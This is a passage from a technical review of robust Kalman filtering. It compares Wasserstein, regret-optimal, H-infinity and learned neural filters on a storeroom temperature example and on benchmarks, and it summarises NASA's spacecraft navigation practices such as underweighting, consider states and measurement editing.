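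*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) stresses that when relative entropy is used to limit how far the true distribution may be from the model, the size of the limit has no effect on the estimate at the current step. The worst-case distribution makes the state more variable but leaves its relation to the reading unchanged, so the ordinary estimate is still the best response. All the robustness comes from the larger variance that the filter carries into the next step.

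Relative entropy is infinite whenever the real system does something the model gives zero probability. For example, if a model of a car treats "position changes by velocity times elapsed time" as exact, no finite tolerance allows for even a slight error in that equation. Zorzi therefore assumes that some noise, however small, affects every equation.

### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance avoids that problem. If each probability distribution is a pile of sand, the distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. A temperature of exactly 20 degrees and one of exactly 20.01 are infinitely far apart in relative entropy, but only 0.01 degrees apart in Wasserstein distance.

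Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let nature choose any Gaussian distribution of the state and reading within a radius ρ of the predicted one. With several states there is no simple formula for the gain, so their filter solves a convex optimisation problem at every step. For the storeroom, the problem reduces to choosing the K that minimises

√((1 − K)²P⁻ + K²r) + ρ√(1 + K²).

The left-hand term is the ordinary root-mean-square error. The right-hand term is the most that shifting the temperature and the reading together can add to it. This second term grows with the gain K, so including it leads to a smaller gain. In one of the paper's examples, the estimator eventually ignores the measurement altogether as ρ grows.

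In a running filter, a stronger effect raises the gain. The filter carries its worst-case error forward as its variance, which raises P⁻ at the next step. With ρ = 0.05 degrees, the storeroom gain settles at 0.213, up from 0.095. The larger variance causes this rise, while the penalty on K lowers the gain by only 0.004.

A separate ball at each step still treats the disturbances as independent over time, but a heater's effects are not. In *Distributionally Robust Kalman Filtering over Finite and Infinite-Horizon*, Kargin, Malik and colleagues (2024) instead put a single ball around the distribution of the whole noise sequence. The disturbances can then be correlated over time in any way that keeps this distribution inside the ball.

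They measure each noise in its own standard deviations and let ρ limit the root-mean-square change per step. If the usual random movement has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, a heater that adds 0.1 degrees at every step shifts each step by one standard deviation, so a ball with ρ = 1 contains it. An engineer who suspects a heater can therefore calculate the radius from the size of its effect.

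As ρ shrinks to zero, the optimal filter becomes the Kalman filter, and as ρ grows without limit it becomes the H-infinity filter. If the storeroom filter must have a constant gain, the best gain is about 0.12 for ρ = 0.1, 0.23 for ρ = 1 and 0.5 for ρ = 10. At ρ = 1, the filter with the best constant gain has a worst-case mean squared error of 1.68, compared with 2.41 for the Kalman filter and 4 for copying the thermometer.

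The optimal filter doesn't have a constant gain. Kargin and colleagues prove that no filter with a finite number of states can reproduce it, so they approximate it with filters that have more states than the model. In a tracking problem with position and velocity, the worst-case error was up to 12 per cent above the optimum with one extra state and within 0.1 per cent of it with two. The extra states let the filter use correlations between disturbances, much as an added disturbance model would.

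Kargin and colleagues assume that the model's matrices are known, and note that any error in them can count as part of the disturbance. As with the H-infinity filter, this works only while the state stays bounded.

### Regret

No estimator can correct for a thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high, yet disturbances of this kind dominate the H-infinity criterion. Oron Sabag and Babak Hassibi proposed a criterion that discounts them. It compares their regret-optimal filter with a clairvoyant estimator, which also uses all future readings. Kargin and colleagues define regret as the filter's error minus the clairvoyant's. The filter minimises the largest regret that disturbances of a given energy can cause.

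In the storeroom, the Kalman filter's error energy exceeds the clairvoyant's by up to 0.91 times the disturbance energy. Copying the thermometer, which is optimal by the H-infinity criterion, is slightly worse, with a maximum excess of almost 1. Among constant gains, about 0.15 gives the smallest maximum excess, 0.46. Judged by this excess, the Kalman filter responds too slowly and the H-infinity limit responds far too readily to noise.

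The clairvoyant estimator also helps explain why accuracy and robustness conflict. Kargin and colleagues prove that a single clairvoyant estimator is optimal for every radius ρ. Under their assumptions, someone who analyses a recording afterwards can therefore be robust without losing accuracy. The tradeoff arises because a filter must produce each estimate before later readings arrive.

The table compares these designs on the storeroom example. It gives the best constant gain for the regret-optimal filter and for the Wasserstein filter with a single ball covering the whole run.

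| Design | Setting | Steady gain | Mean squared error when the model is right | Mean squared error under drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | none | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.955 |
| Regret-optimal | none | 0.15 | 0.107 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein, one ball per step | ρ = 0.05 degrees | 0.21 | 0.136 | 0.26 |
| Wasserstein, one ball for the whole run | ρ = 1 | 0.23 | 0.144 | 0.24 |
| Relative entropy | c = 0.031 | 0.24 | 0.152 | 0.24 |
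| Risk-sensitive | θ = 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.193 | 0.23 |

With one state and a constant gain, the designs differ only in the value of that gain. Raising it from 0.21 to 0.31 hardly changes the error under drift but increases the error with a correct model by more than 40 per cent. The regret-optimal filter has no radius to set, though it still needs the noise variances as weights.

### Uncertain parameters

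Sayed's filter of 2001 addresses errors in the model's matrices directly. Take the storeroom with the chemical reaction, where x is the temperature above the outside air, and suppose that x may grow or shrink by up to 2 per cent per step. When a reading y arrives, the filter reconsiders its previous estimate x̂ and chooses the x and w that minimise

(x − x̂)²/P + w²/q + (|y − x − w| + 0.02|x|)²/r.

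A Kalman filter minimises the same sum without the 0.02|x|. That term is the most the unknown growth can contribute to the mismatch between prediction and reading. Every term is a square with a positive weight, so a minimum always exists.

With several states, the filter finds the minimum by searching over a single correction parameter. The search is easy because the function has only one local minimum, but it has to be repeated at every step, so Sayed suggests setting the parameter to a fixed multiple of its smallest permitted value instead. The filter then treats the sensor as more accurate than it is and pulls the estimate slightly towards states in which the uncertain parameters matter less.

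With a multiple of 1.5, the storeroom filter acts as if the thermometer's noise variance were 1/3 instead of 1, and its gain rises from 0.095 to 0.159. If the temperature actually grows by 2 per cent per step, the estimate ends up about 9 per cent too low, compared with 16 per cent for the Kalman filter.

With the shortcut, the factor of 1/3 depends only on the multiple, so a filter designed for an uncertainty of 0.02 per cent would have practically the same gain as one designed for 2 per cent. The full search avoids this because its correction fades as the uncertainty shrinks.

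Xu and Mannor (2008), in *A Kalman Filter Design Based on the Performance/Robustness Tradeoff*, report that Sayed's filter is too cautious when the uncertainty is small. They propose minimising a mixture at each step:

α × (the Kalman filter's sum) + (1 − α) × (Sayed's worst-case sum).

This is the Kalman filter at α = 1 and Sayed's filter at α = 0. Because both sums are convex, each mixture gives an estimate that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on the other, and every such estimate corresponds to some α. Shrinking the uncertainty set doesn't guarantee this. Xu and Mannor recommend α = 0.8 based on one simulated system, where 0.6 also worked well.

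In the storeroom, with the same shortcut, α = 0.8 gives a gain of 0.11 and an estimate about 14 per cent too low, which removes most of the protection. The best mixture evidently depends on the system. The optimality also applies only to the two sums at a single step, while an engineer usually cares about the error over a whole run. For the long run, Xu and Mannor prove that the filter reaches a steady state and, under the same stability condition as Sayed's guarantee, that its error variance stays bounded.

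### The price of robustness

A little robustness adds almost no error when the model is correct. If the engineer uses an H-infinity filter with 1/γ² = 0.2 in the storeroom, the gain rises from 0.095 to 0.105. The error with a correct model increases by 0.5 per cent, while the error under the heater's drift falls by 18 per cent.

The Kalman gain minimizes the average error, so a small change in gain barely raises it. The shift in gain is roughly proportional to 1/γ², and the increase in average error is proportional to the square of that shift, or 1/γ⁴. Doubling 1/γ² from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the increase by about 4.5. The heater's error is not at its minimum at the Kalman gain and changes steeply there, so even a small increase in gain has a noticeable effect on it.

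*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves bounds of this kind for systems with many states. The disturbances have a random part and a hostile part. The hostile part can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the random noise, but it incurs a penalty of γ² per unit of energy. The paper examines how much performance the resulting design loses when the hostile part is absent.

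For a controller that sees the full state, the loss is at most proportional to 1/γ⁴. The bound grows when the control inputs can barely move some part of the state. A lower bound also scales as 1/γ⁴, so the rate is exact for such controllers when γ is large.

The counterpart for estimation covers attacks on the state but not on the sensor. It bounds the increase in the total mean squared error of the predicted state:

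increase ≤ C · (m/(γ² − m))² · (1 + 1/√ω)².

Here m reflects how strongly an attack can affect the estimation error, and C collects the remaining factors, including how slowly the filter's errors die out. For large γ, the bound again falls as 1/γ⁴. ω measures observability, which takes the place of controllability. The bound grows without limit as ω approaches zero, and it applies only above a minimum γ, which rises as ω falls.

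Observability describes how clearly differences in the state show up in the readings. Suppose a car's GPS gives its position every second. Two cars in the same place whose speeds differ by 1 metre per second will be a metre apart at the next fix. If the fixes come every tenth of a second, the cars will be only 10 centimetres apart, and a filter that infers speed from two successive fixes has to multiply the difference between them by ten, which also multiplies the errors in the fixes by ten.

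The observability gramian expresses this as a matrix. For any starting state, it gives the energy of the readings that the state would produce without noise, and ω is the smallest such energy over all starting states of length 1. ω is 0.38 for two fixes one second apart and 0.005 for two fixes a tenth of a second apart.

In the storeroom example, the H-infinity filter's extra error can rise quickly. If the thermometer moves by only half a degree for each degree of change, with the same noise, the best possible error roughly doubles. The error of the H-infinity filter with 1/γ² = 0.2 is then 31 per cent above the best possible, compared with 0.5 per cent before. The gap grows because each reading now contributes only 0.25 units of information, and the filter subtracts 0.2 of them.

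The theorem is less precise than this example. For systems with several states, the lower bound on the loss becomes negative when γ is large, so it doesn't establish that a loss is unavoidable there. Lee and colleagues obtain a useful lower bound for a single state, with attacks on both the state and the sensor. In their numerical example, this bound follows the true loss closely, while the upper bound is too high by several orders of magnitude. The bounds therefore indicate which systems will lose more, but an engineer who needs the actual loss has to compute it for the specific system.

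Lee and colleagues simulated a system with position and velocity and found, as predicted, that the tradeoff became more severe as the position readings gave less information about the velocity. When a controller had to act on the estimates, poor observability and poor controllability made each other's effects worse.

If nature can attack only the sensor readings, the safest response changes direction. *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* considers a filter that multiplies the recorded readings y by a matrix L, and an attack whose size is at most ε. The attack raises the mean squared error by at least

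2ε · E‖Lᵀ(x − Ly)‖ + ε² · (smallest eigenvalue of LᵀL),

where E is the average over the random noise, and by at most the same expression with the largest eigenvalue. Large weights on the readings make the attack more effective, so a filter can protect itself by reducing them. Against attacks on the state, the storeroom filter had to raise its gain. The engineer has to decide which part of the system is in doubt before "more robust" has a definite meaning for the gain.

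Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti studied a different attack in 2020, on a controller that relies on learned perception. The attack changes the covariance of the sensor noise, which remains Gaussian. According to *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, they prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in this setting but do not quantify the conflict.

The bounds on the performance lost to robustness assume that the system is linear, that its matrices are known and constant, and that only the disturbances are worst-case. The heater fits these assumptions, but the chemical reaction doesn't. Sayed's guarantee allows for wrong matrices, but it doesn't compare the filter's error with that of a filter that has the right matrices.

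## Simulations and recorded data: robust filters against the Kalman filter

Theoretical bounds on the accuracy lost by making a filter robust can exceed the actual loss by orders of magnitude, so engineers usually compare filters by running them on the same data. In a simulation, they know the true state and can measure every filter's error exactly. They also have to choose how the model will be wrong, and that choice often determines which filter performs best.

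### One uncertain number

Sayed tested the regularised filter of 2001 on a small system from earlier work on robust filtering:

x₁(t+1) = 0.98 x₁ + a x₂ + w₁

x₂(t+1) = 0.98 x₂ + w₂

y = x₁ − x₂ + v

The two process noises have variances of about 2, and the sensor noise has a variance of 1. The filters assume that a is 0.02, but its true value can lie between about −0.08 and 0.12. The test is demanding because the sensor measures only the difference between the states. If a were zero, no filter could determine from the readings whether both states were high or both were low.

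Each run used one randomly chosen value of a for all 1,000 steps, and Sayed averaged the squared errors over 500 runs. The results are in decibels, so an increase of 10 means ten times the error variance. The last row of the table, calculated from the system's equations, gives the error of an estimator that ignores the readings.

| Estimator | Steady error in decibels | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
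| Kalman filter with the true a | 18 | 63 |
| Sayed's filter | 20 | 100 |
| Kalman filter with the assumed a | 22 | 160 |
| Always guessing zero | 25 | 330 |

Sayed's filter removed more than half of the extra error caused by the wrong value of *a*. When Sayed made the range of *a* ten times as wide, the Kalman filter's error was about 23 decibels higher than that of a Kalman filter with the true model, a factor of 200.

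An H-infinity filter also performed well over the 1,000 steps. Sayed had to choose a fairly large γ to keep its existence condition satisfied for that long, and when the runs continued, the condition failed at step 1,441. The error variance then peaked near 90 decibels, or about a billion, while the other filters performed as before. An engineer who had tested the filter for only 1,000 steps would have seen no sign of this failure in its errors. Sayed also identified a value of γ that would have kept the filter working indefinitely.

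A set-valued filter failed much sooner. It computes ellipsoids of possible states while allowing for model errors and, unlike the simpler set-membership estimators, has its own existence condition. In the run Sayed plots, its estimates diverged around step 64. They also diverged repeatedly with other random values of a, so Sayed left the filter out of the remaining tests.

The ranking also depended on the sign of the error. The Kalman filter did as well as the robust filters or better when the true a was at or below the assumed value, but noticeably worse when a was at or above it. The likely reason, judging from the equations, is that a positive a makes the two states rise and fall together, so their sum, which the sensor doesn't measure, varies more. The variance of the sum is about 1,300 at the top of the range, compared with 175 under the assumed model and 300 at the bottom. Averaging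 over both signs hides that almost all the benefit of the robust filters comes from positive errors.

Xu and Mannor reran the benchmark with the assumed a raised to 0.39 and the uncertainty kept at about 0.10 either way, which made the error small relative to the parameter. Sayed's filter now settled near 23 decibels and the Kalman filter near 16, so Sayed's filter had about five times the error variance. Xu and Mannor's own filter, which mixes the two criteria, matched the Kalman filter here, and with the tenfold range it was only 1 decibel worse than Sayed's. Sayed's filter also compared less well when a changed at random at every step, probably because errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

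In all these tests the Kalman filter used the assumed model and the true noise variances. None of the tests included the obvious alternative, a Kalman filter with more process noise. Sayed included guaranteed-cost filters, which keep the long-run error variance below a fixed bound for every model in the uncertainty set, and their steady-state error was about the same as the new filter's. Sayed remarks that such a design in effect raises the assumed process noise, whereas the new filter lowers the assumed measurement noise. A Kalman filter with a well-chosen increase in process noise might therefore have removed much of the difference in error.

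### Wrong noise levels

The effect of tuning is easier to calculate in an example that Simon (2001), in *From Here to Infinity*, wrote for programmers of embedded systems. A vehicle measures its velocity ten times a second. The Kalman filter assumes a measurement error of 2 feet per second and random accelerations of 0.2 feet per second squared. In reality the measurement error is spread evenly between −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.58, and the accelerations are twice as large as assumed. Over a simulated minute, the H-infinity filter estimated the velocity noticeably better than the Kalman filter and the position much better. (Simon defines γ the other way round, so that a larger value means a more robust filter.)

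Like the storeroom temperature, the velocity in this example takes a small random step between readings, and the sensor measures it directly, so the same formulas give each filter's long-run error.

| Filter | Gain for velocity | Typical velocity error, feet per second |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman, wrong noise levels | 0.010 | 0.28 |
| H-infinity, Simon's steady gain | 0.09 | 0.153 |
| Kalman, right noise levels | 0.067 | 0.149 |

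The Kalman filter performed worse than the H-infinity filter because its gain was about a seventh of what it should have been. An engineer who had measured the sensor's noise on a test bench and driven the road once would have ended up with a Kalman filter slightly better than the H-infinity one. The example shows that an H-infinity filter can do nearly as well as a well-tuned Kalman filter without exact noise levels, provided that its designer chooses suitable weights.

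Simon notes that the noise differs from run to run and that the Kalman filter does better in some runs. Simon also writes that the Kalman filter generally performs better than the H-infinity filter and is often easier to tune. The H-infinity filter has five quantities to set, four of them matrices.

*Robust H_2 Filtering For Structured Uncertainty* compares two ways of handling uncertain parameters. One minimises the worst-case mean squared error. The other treats the parameters as random and averages over them, which gives a larger Kalman filter whose noise covariances allow for the uncertainty. The paper concludes that the error bound guaranteed by the worst-case method may exceed the error from not filtering at all. The filter's actual error may be much smaller than the bound, as it was for the H-infinity filter in the storeroom, but such a guarantee doesn't assure an engineer that the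 filter helps.

In applied fields, the usual argument for H-infinity filters has been that the noise statistics are unknown. Wang and Cai (2008), in *Robust data assimilation in hydrological modeling*, make this argument for models of river basins, where errors are often biased and rarely Gaussian. *Dealing with Unknown and Biased Errors in Hydrological Modeling* (2007) describes the H-infinity filter as less sensitive to uncertainty in the inputs' statistics and in the model's structure. Lu (2010), in *Using a H-infinty filter assimilation procedure to estimate root zone soil water*, uses a filter to infer the water around the roots from readings of only the soil's surface. Lu reports that Kalman filters are inaccurate at this when the soil's hydraulic parameters are poorly estimated, and calls the H-infinity filter superior. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of robust H filter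 and Kalman filter for initial alignment*, compare the two filters for inertial navigation systems.

An engineer who doesn't know the noise statistics has good reason to distrust a Kalman filter with guessed covariances, but weaker reason to prefer an H-infinity filter, because they can also tune the Kalman filter on data. Luo and Hoteit, for example, tested their H-infinity ensemble filter against the corresponding ordinary filter. Certain kinds of covariance inflation are equivalent to the H-infinity design, so a comparison with an uninflated filter mostly measures the value of inflation.

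### Estimators that guarantee a set

Set-membership estimators need a different kind of test because all of them return sets that contain the true state as long as their bounds hold. They differ in the size of the sets and the time needed to compute them. Holzinger and Althoff (2026), in *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems*, implemented 14 such estimators in one software package and gave each the same starting set and bounds. They tested the estimators on an oscillator, in a nearly linear and a strongly nonlinear version, and on chains of 6 and 30 connected water tanks.

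| Test system | Estimators that lasted 100 steps | Shape used by the tightest estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, nearly linear | 14 | ellipsoid |
| Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 10 | constrained zonotope |
| 6 tanks | 12 | constrained zonotope |
| 30 tanks | 3 | box |

The table ranks tightness by the average width of the sets over many directions, using only the first 40 steps for the 30 tanks. The ellipsoid method had the tightest sets on the easy oscillator and failed on the hard one. With 30 tanks, two methods stopped at the first step because they have to examine every corner of a 30-dimensional box, which has about a billion corners. In most of the other failures, the sets grew until they included negative water levels, for which the model's square roots have no real value. One of the three methods that did not fail needed more than a second for each half-second step, so it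 could not have run in real time.

For linear systems, the more exact shapes have a clearer advantage. On a six-variable model of a car changing lanes, constrained zonotopes gave bounds within 5 per cent of the tightest for every variable, while ellipsoids gave bounds for the yaw rate that were 66 to 486 times as wide. Updating a constrained zonotope took about 3 milliseconds, well within the 10-millisecond step, but computing the bounds for a single variable from it took almost half a second.

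Holzinger and Althoff could not find one configuration that suited every method, so they compromised, and they prepared the equations by hand for the methods that benefit from it. Careful tuning of a single method could change its rank. They also gave every estimator the correct model and correct bounds, so the test measures conservatism but not what happens when a bound is too small.

### A Kalman filter tuned like its rival

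Greenberg and colleagues found the problem of the untuned baseline in their own research. They had built a neural filter for a Doppler radar that tracks manoeuvring targets. It used a recurrent network to predict the motion and was clearly more accurate than the Kalman filter. While checking which parts of the design mattered, they noticed that the two filters differed in tuning as well as structure. They had trained the network to minimise tracking error, but had set the Kalman filter's Q and R to the measured noise covariances, as textbooks recommend.

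They then trained the Kalman filter in the same way. The procedure runs the filter on recordings with known true states, computes the squared error, and adjusts Q and R by gradient descent to reduce it. Adjusting Q or R directly could produce an invalid covariance matrix, so the procedure instead adjusts a triangular matrix L and sets Q = LLᵀ, which is always valid. The trained Kalman filter beat the neural one on both turning and straight-flying targets, so the network's whole advantage had come from the training.

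*The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) had already reported that a neural filter's advantage vanished once the Kalman filter was optimised. Greenberg and colleagues list ten earlier studies that compared neural filters with a Kalman filter that had not been optimised. Some of these studies set the Kalman filter's noise levels by measurement, some used rules of thumb, and some did not address the choice. Their neural filters may still be better than an optimised Kalman filter, but the experiments can't show it.

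The simplified radar problem described earlier shows why the true noise covariances can be the wrong setting. To interpret the Doppler reading, the filter needs the direction to the target, which it takes from a noisy position measurement, so an error in the direction acts as additional Doppler noise. Training raised the assumed Doppler noise about thirteenfold relative to the position noise and cut the mean squared error by 44 per cent, from 152 to 84. Scaling the whole measurement noise covariance R by one factor would not have helped, because only one entry was too small.

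The gains elsewhere were smaller. Greenberg and colleagues tested four versions of the Kalman filter in five radar scenarios. The trained filter won all 20 comparisons, but for the plain Kalman filter the margin was below 1 per cent in two scenarios and about 6 per cent in the most realistic one. On simulated lidar data from a self-driving car, training cut the error by 10 per cent. The filter was also tested on recorded street videos, where it had to predict each pedestrian's position in the next frame. After training on 1,117 paths from three videos, it had an 18 per cent lower mean squared error than the standard filter on 1,208 paths from a fourth.

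Better estimates of the noise would not have produced these gains. When Greenberg and colleagues gave the standard filter the exact covariance of the radar noise, its error stayed almost the same in most scenarios. In the most realistic scenario, more training data made the standard filter worse, because the data improved its estimate of the noise covariance, and the true covariance was not the best setting for the filter.

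For the storeroom, the same training gives the smallest error at a gain of about 0.28 if every recording includes the heater. The mean squared error under drift is then 0.23, as low as that of any robust design in the earlier tables. If half of the recordings include the heater, the best gain is about 0.23, close to the 0.243 of the H-infinity filter at its 0.9 setting. If none do, training leaves the gain at 0.095 and the filter as vulnerable to the heater as before, so tuning on data can replace a robust design only for errors that the data contain.

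Greenberg and colleagues found that the trained filter had some tolerance for unfamiliar conditions. They trained both filters on one radar scenario and tested them on another, for every pair of scenarios. The trained filter usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin, and in the few cases where it did worse, the gap was small. But all the scenarios used the same kind of radar, so the test does not cover new sensor faults.

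Training for accuracy also leaves the overall scale of Q, R and the starting covariance undetermined, because the gain, and therefore the squared error, depends only on their relative sizes. A filter trained in this way may give excellent estimates with meaningless error bars, unless the engineer checks the innovations separately.

### KalmanNet and later neural filters

One of the ten studies introduced KalmanNet, which Guy Revach and colleagues published in 2022. It keeps the Kalman filter's prediction and correction steps but calculates the gain with a recurrent network, which takes recent innovations and changes in the state estimate as input, so the engineer no longer needs Q or R. The original design gives no error bars and does not limit the gain. *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (2026) reports that the lack of a limit can make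 the estimates diverge early in training on a chaotic test system.

Several successors are designed to supply the error bars. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) tested one under measurement noise that differed from the training noise, and the network's accuracy stayed close to the optimal Kalman filter's. The network also adapted its gain when the noise changed during a run, although its training data included no such changes. But the covariances it learned, which provide its error bars, did not always match its actual errors.

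*Unscented KalmanNet* (2026) compares a neural filter with a classical baseline, the unscented Kalman filter, which is a common variant for nonlinear systems. The test data were recorded drone flights, with true positions from a laser tracker. The researchers trained the neural filter on all the flights but one, tested it on the remaining flight, and repeated this for each flight. Its position error averaged 0.43 metres, 22 per cent lower than the baseline's, and its velocity error was 34 per cent lower.

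The difference in error bars was much larger. The researchers divided each filter's squared error by the variance it reported, which should average 1 if the reported variance is accurate. The neural filter averaged 1.82, an earlier neural design 3.31, and the unscented Kalman filter 20.34. The unscented Kalman filter therefore understated its error variance about twentyfold, probably because its noise levels did not suit these flights. Some of the neural filter's advantage may come from tuning, as in the radar study, and comparing it with a baseline trained on the same flights would show how much.

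Other recent work has stronger baselines. *Schur-Neural KF* (2026) multiplies the predicted covariance of its baseline extended Kalman filter by a constant chosen to minimise validation error. It also tests a network of the same size without the paper's main innovation, which separates the benefit of the innovation from the benefit of using a network. Tuning a single inflation factor is still much more limited than fully training Q and R, and it could not have raised the Doppler noise alone in the radar example.

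*KILO-EKF* (2026) shows how much calibration matters when the error lies in the measurement model. The system estimates a position from a tag and a set of anchors. One baseline uses the tag and anchor geometry from the design, and another uses a perturbed version of it. Even mild perturbations noticeably increased the error, and the two filters calibrated on data did better than both baselines. In a test that varied the amount of training data, the learned measurement model beat that test's baselines only when it had the full 30 minutes of data.

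A neural component adds little where the classical model is already good, as orbital mechanics is for satellites. In simulations of satellite tracking, *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) used a small network to rescale Q and R during the run. The resulting filter was about as accurate as the extended, unscented and adaptive Kalman filters.

Some filters omit the dynamics model and learn to map readings to states. *Model-Free Neural Filtering* (2026) compares such networks with classical filters on nonlinear systems. Mamba and Mamba-2 performed best among the networks. Both carry a compact internal state from step to step, as recursive filters do. The paper attributes part of their success to this similarity, which helps when data are limited and runs are long.

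### The choice of error

The test conditions can favour one side even when both filters are well tuned. *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests a neural filter by adding noise to the observations. The network gets no further training, and the classical filters keep their original noise covariance, R. This treats both sides alike and fairly represents a sensor that deteriorates unnoticed. In practice, though, a chi-squared test on the innovations would often reveal the added noise, and an engineer could then raise R. An adaptive Kalman filter would be a better comparison for that case.

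Some benchmarks accidentally introduce a model error. *Performance of the Kalman Filter and Smoother for Benchmark Studies* (2025) points out that tracking benchmarks often fix one path for the target and repeat the test with new measurement noise. The Kalman filter assumes that the path is random too. Suppose the storeroom temperature rises during the first hour of the fixed path. The filter will lag during that hour in every repetition, so it will appear biased, and its reported variance will not match its errors. Averaged over all the paths the model allows, the filter would be unbiased and its variance correct.

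Which filter looks best also depends on the measure of error. Kargin and colleagues plot the worst-case expected error of their filter alongside those of the Kalman and H-infinity filters. Their filter minimises exactly this quantity, so the plot shows the size of the gain but not whether the worst case is the right thing to minimise. Mean squared error under the nominal model would favour the Kalman filter just as surely.

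A simulation can show that a failure is possible, as Sayed's did for the H-infinity filter at step 1,441. It can also show whether one filter keeps its advantage when the other gets the same tuning. It can't show how often a given model error will occur in use, and the choice of filter may depend on that. In the storeroom, the H-infinity filter at its 0.9 setting increases the mean squared error by 0.057 when the model is right and reduces it by 0.72 when the heater is on. If the heater stays on for long spells, the H-infinity filter has the lower average error only if those spells make up more than about 7 per cent of the time. The engineer has to use records of the storeroom to find out how much of the time the heater is on.

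## Deployed systems: what engineers adopted and what went wrong

Spacecraft navigators have had about sixty years to learn which model errors occur in flight and which remedies are worth using. *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), the second edition of a handbook first published in 2018, collects NASA's experience. It recommends the extended Kalman filter as the starting point for onboard spacecraft navigation, and much of the rest describes adjustments that keep this filter working when its assumptions fail. Neither the index of recommended practices nor any title in the bibliography mentions H-infinity or set-membership filters.

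### Process noise in orbit

Raising the assumed process noise, which helped in the storeroom, is also standard practice for spacecraft in orbit. Orbital mechanics gives the engineer an idea of how much to add. A spacecraft in a slightly larger orbit takes longer to complete each revolution, so a small error in the estimated size of the orbit causes a growing position error along the track. If the estimated radius of a circular orbit is wrong by 10 metres, the predicted position will be off by about 94 metres after one revolution and 188 metres after two.

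Navigators tune the noise to match this growth. If white noise of intensity q disturbs the speed along the track, the variance of the position along the track after a time t is about 3qt³, provided that t is longer than one orbit. The engineer simulates the flight with the best available model and measures the typical drift of the filter's simpler model over one orbital period T. A good first setting is then

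q = (typical drift)² / (3T³).

With a drift of 100 metres in one orbit, the filter's predicted error is 6.4 kilometres after sixteen orbits, or about a day in low orbit. Engineers then adjust the setting by trial. *Filter parameter tuning analysis for operational orbit determination support*, a NASA study of several Earth-orbiting spacecraft, found no sharply defined best setting, so the first guess doesn't have to be very accurate.

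As a shortcut, some engineers add a fixed matrix to the covariance at every step without deriving it from the dynamics. If they later halve the time step, the filter adds noise twice as often and the old tuning is wrong.

White noise is also a poor model of a lasting force, such as drag from an atmosphere denser than predicted. For such forces, the handbook describes a filter that adds unknown accelerations to the state and estimates them, much as a storeroom filter could estimate the rate of warming. Each estimated acceleration fades exponentially unless new measurements renew it.

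Carpenter and D'Souza recommend the same fading model for sensor biases. This model avoids two problems. If an engineer models a bias as constant, the filter's computed uncertainty about it keeps shrinking, and the filter eventually stops correcting its estimate. If the engineer models the bias as a random walk, its variance grows without limit whenever measurements stop.

### Underweighting

Spacecraft filters can also become overconfident because they treat curved relationships as straight lines. Suppose a spacecraft is 50 kilometres from its target and 3 kilometres to one side of where the filter places it. The filter's linear approximation gives a range about 90 metres too short. If the range sensor is accurate to 10 metres, the filter treats the 90-metre difference as reliable information about the spacecraft's position. It then reports an uncertainty of about 10 metres in the measured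 direction and gives later readings too little weight.

William Lear's remedy for the Space Shuttle, called underweighting, was to add a fraction β of the predicted uncertainty to the innovation's variance:

S = (1 + β) H P⁻ Hᵀ + R.

The Shuttle used β = 0.2 when the overall position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 metres, and zero otherwise. With an initial uncertainty of 3,000 metres in one direction and a sensor accurate to 10 metres, an ordinary filter's computed uncertainty would fall to 10 metres after one reading. With Lear's rule, it falls to about 1,200 metres after the first reading and 500 after the second. The rule then switches off, and the third reading brings it down to 10 metres. By then the estimate is usually close enough to the truth for the linear approximation to work.

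Underweighting lowers the gain and extra process noise raises it, so neither can replace the other. The handbook also advises against inflating the sensor's noise variance by a constant factor instead, because the neglected curvature depends on how uncertain the position is, which the sensor's noise level doesn't reflect. NASA used underweighting again on Orion's first test flight and on Artemis I.

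### Consider states

The innovations can't reveal a constant calibration error in the storeroom thermometer. Adding the error to the estimated quantities would not help, but ignoring it makes the reported uncertainty too small, a condition Carpenter and D'Souza call "filter smugness".

In the 1960s, Stanley Schmidt, who adapted Kalman's method for Apollo, found a compromise, originally to save computing time. The filter includes the uncertain quantity, called a consider state, in its covariance but never updates its value. If the storeroom engineer knows only that the calibration error is typically about half a degree, the filter's steady gain stays at 0.095 and the estimate is no better, but the reported error rises from 0.31 to a more realistic 0.59 degrees.

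Engineers still use the method in new designs. In *Flight-Ready Precise and Robust Carrier-Phase GNSS Navigation Software for Distributed Space Systems*, Low, Bell and D'Amico (2025) built navigation software around a consider filter for satellites flying in formation. According to the title, the software is ready for flight, which is weaker evidence than a record of service.

### Measurement editing

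Editing, NASA's term for gating, means discarding measurements whose innovations are too large. Engineers do this partly to catch faulty sensors, but Carpenter and D'Souza consider it essential for an extended Kalman filter even with perfect sensors, because a very large correction takes the filter outside the region where its linear approximations hold.

The storeroom example shows how editing can fail. Suppose the filter discards any reading that differs from its prediction by more than three of the standard deviations it computes, or about 3.2 degrees. Someone opens an outside door, and the temperature drops 8 degrees and stays there. Each discarded reading adds 0.01 to P⁻, which slowly raises that limit, but the filter will typically discard about 270 readings before it accepts one. Without editing, the average error would fall below 1 degree after 21 readings, but a single faulty reading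 100 degrees too high would shift the estimate by 9.5 degrees.

The handbook therefore recommends a three-position switch for each type of measurement: apply the test, always reject, or always accept. If a filter has become overconfident but its estimate still looks sound, controllers should be able to reset the covariance and keep the estimate. They should also have a backup trajectory that no measurement has altered since it began. NASA (2020) gave the same advice in a technical bulletin. These measures help only if controllers on the ground have time to act, which they rarely do during a landing or a fast flyby.

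### Deep Space 1 and Curiosity

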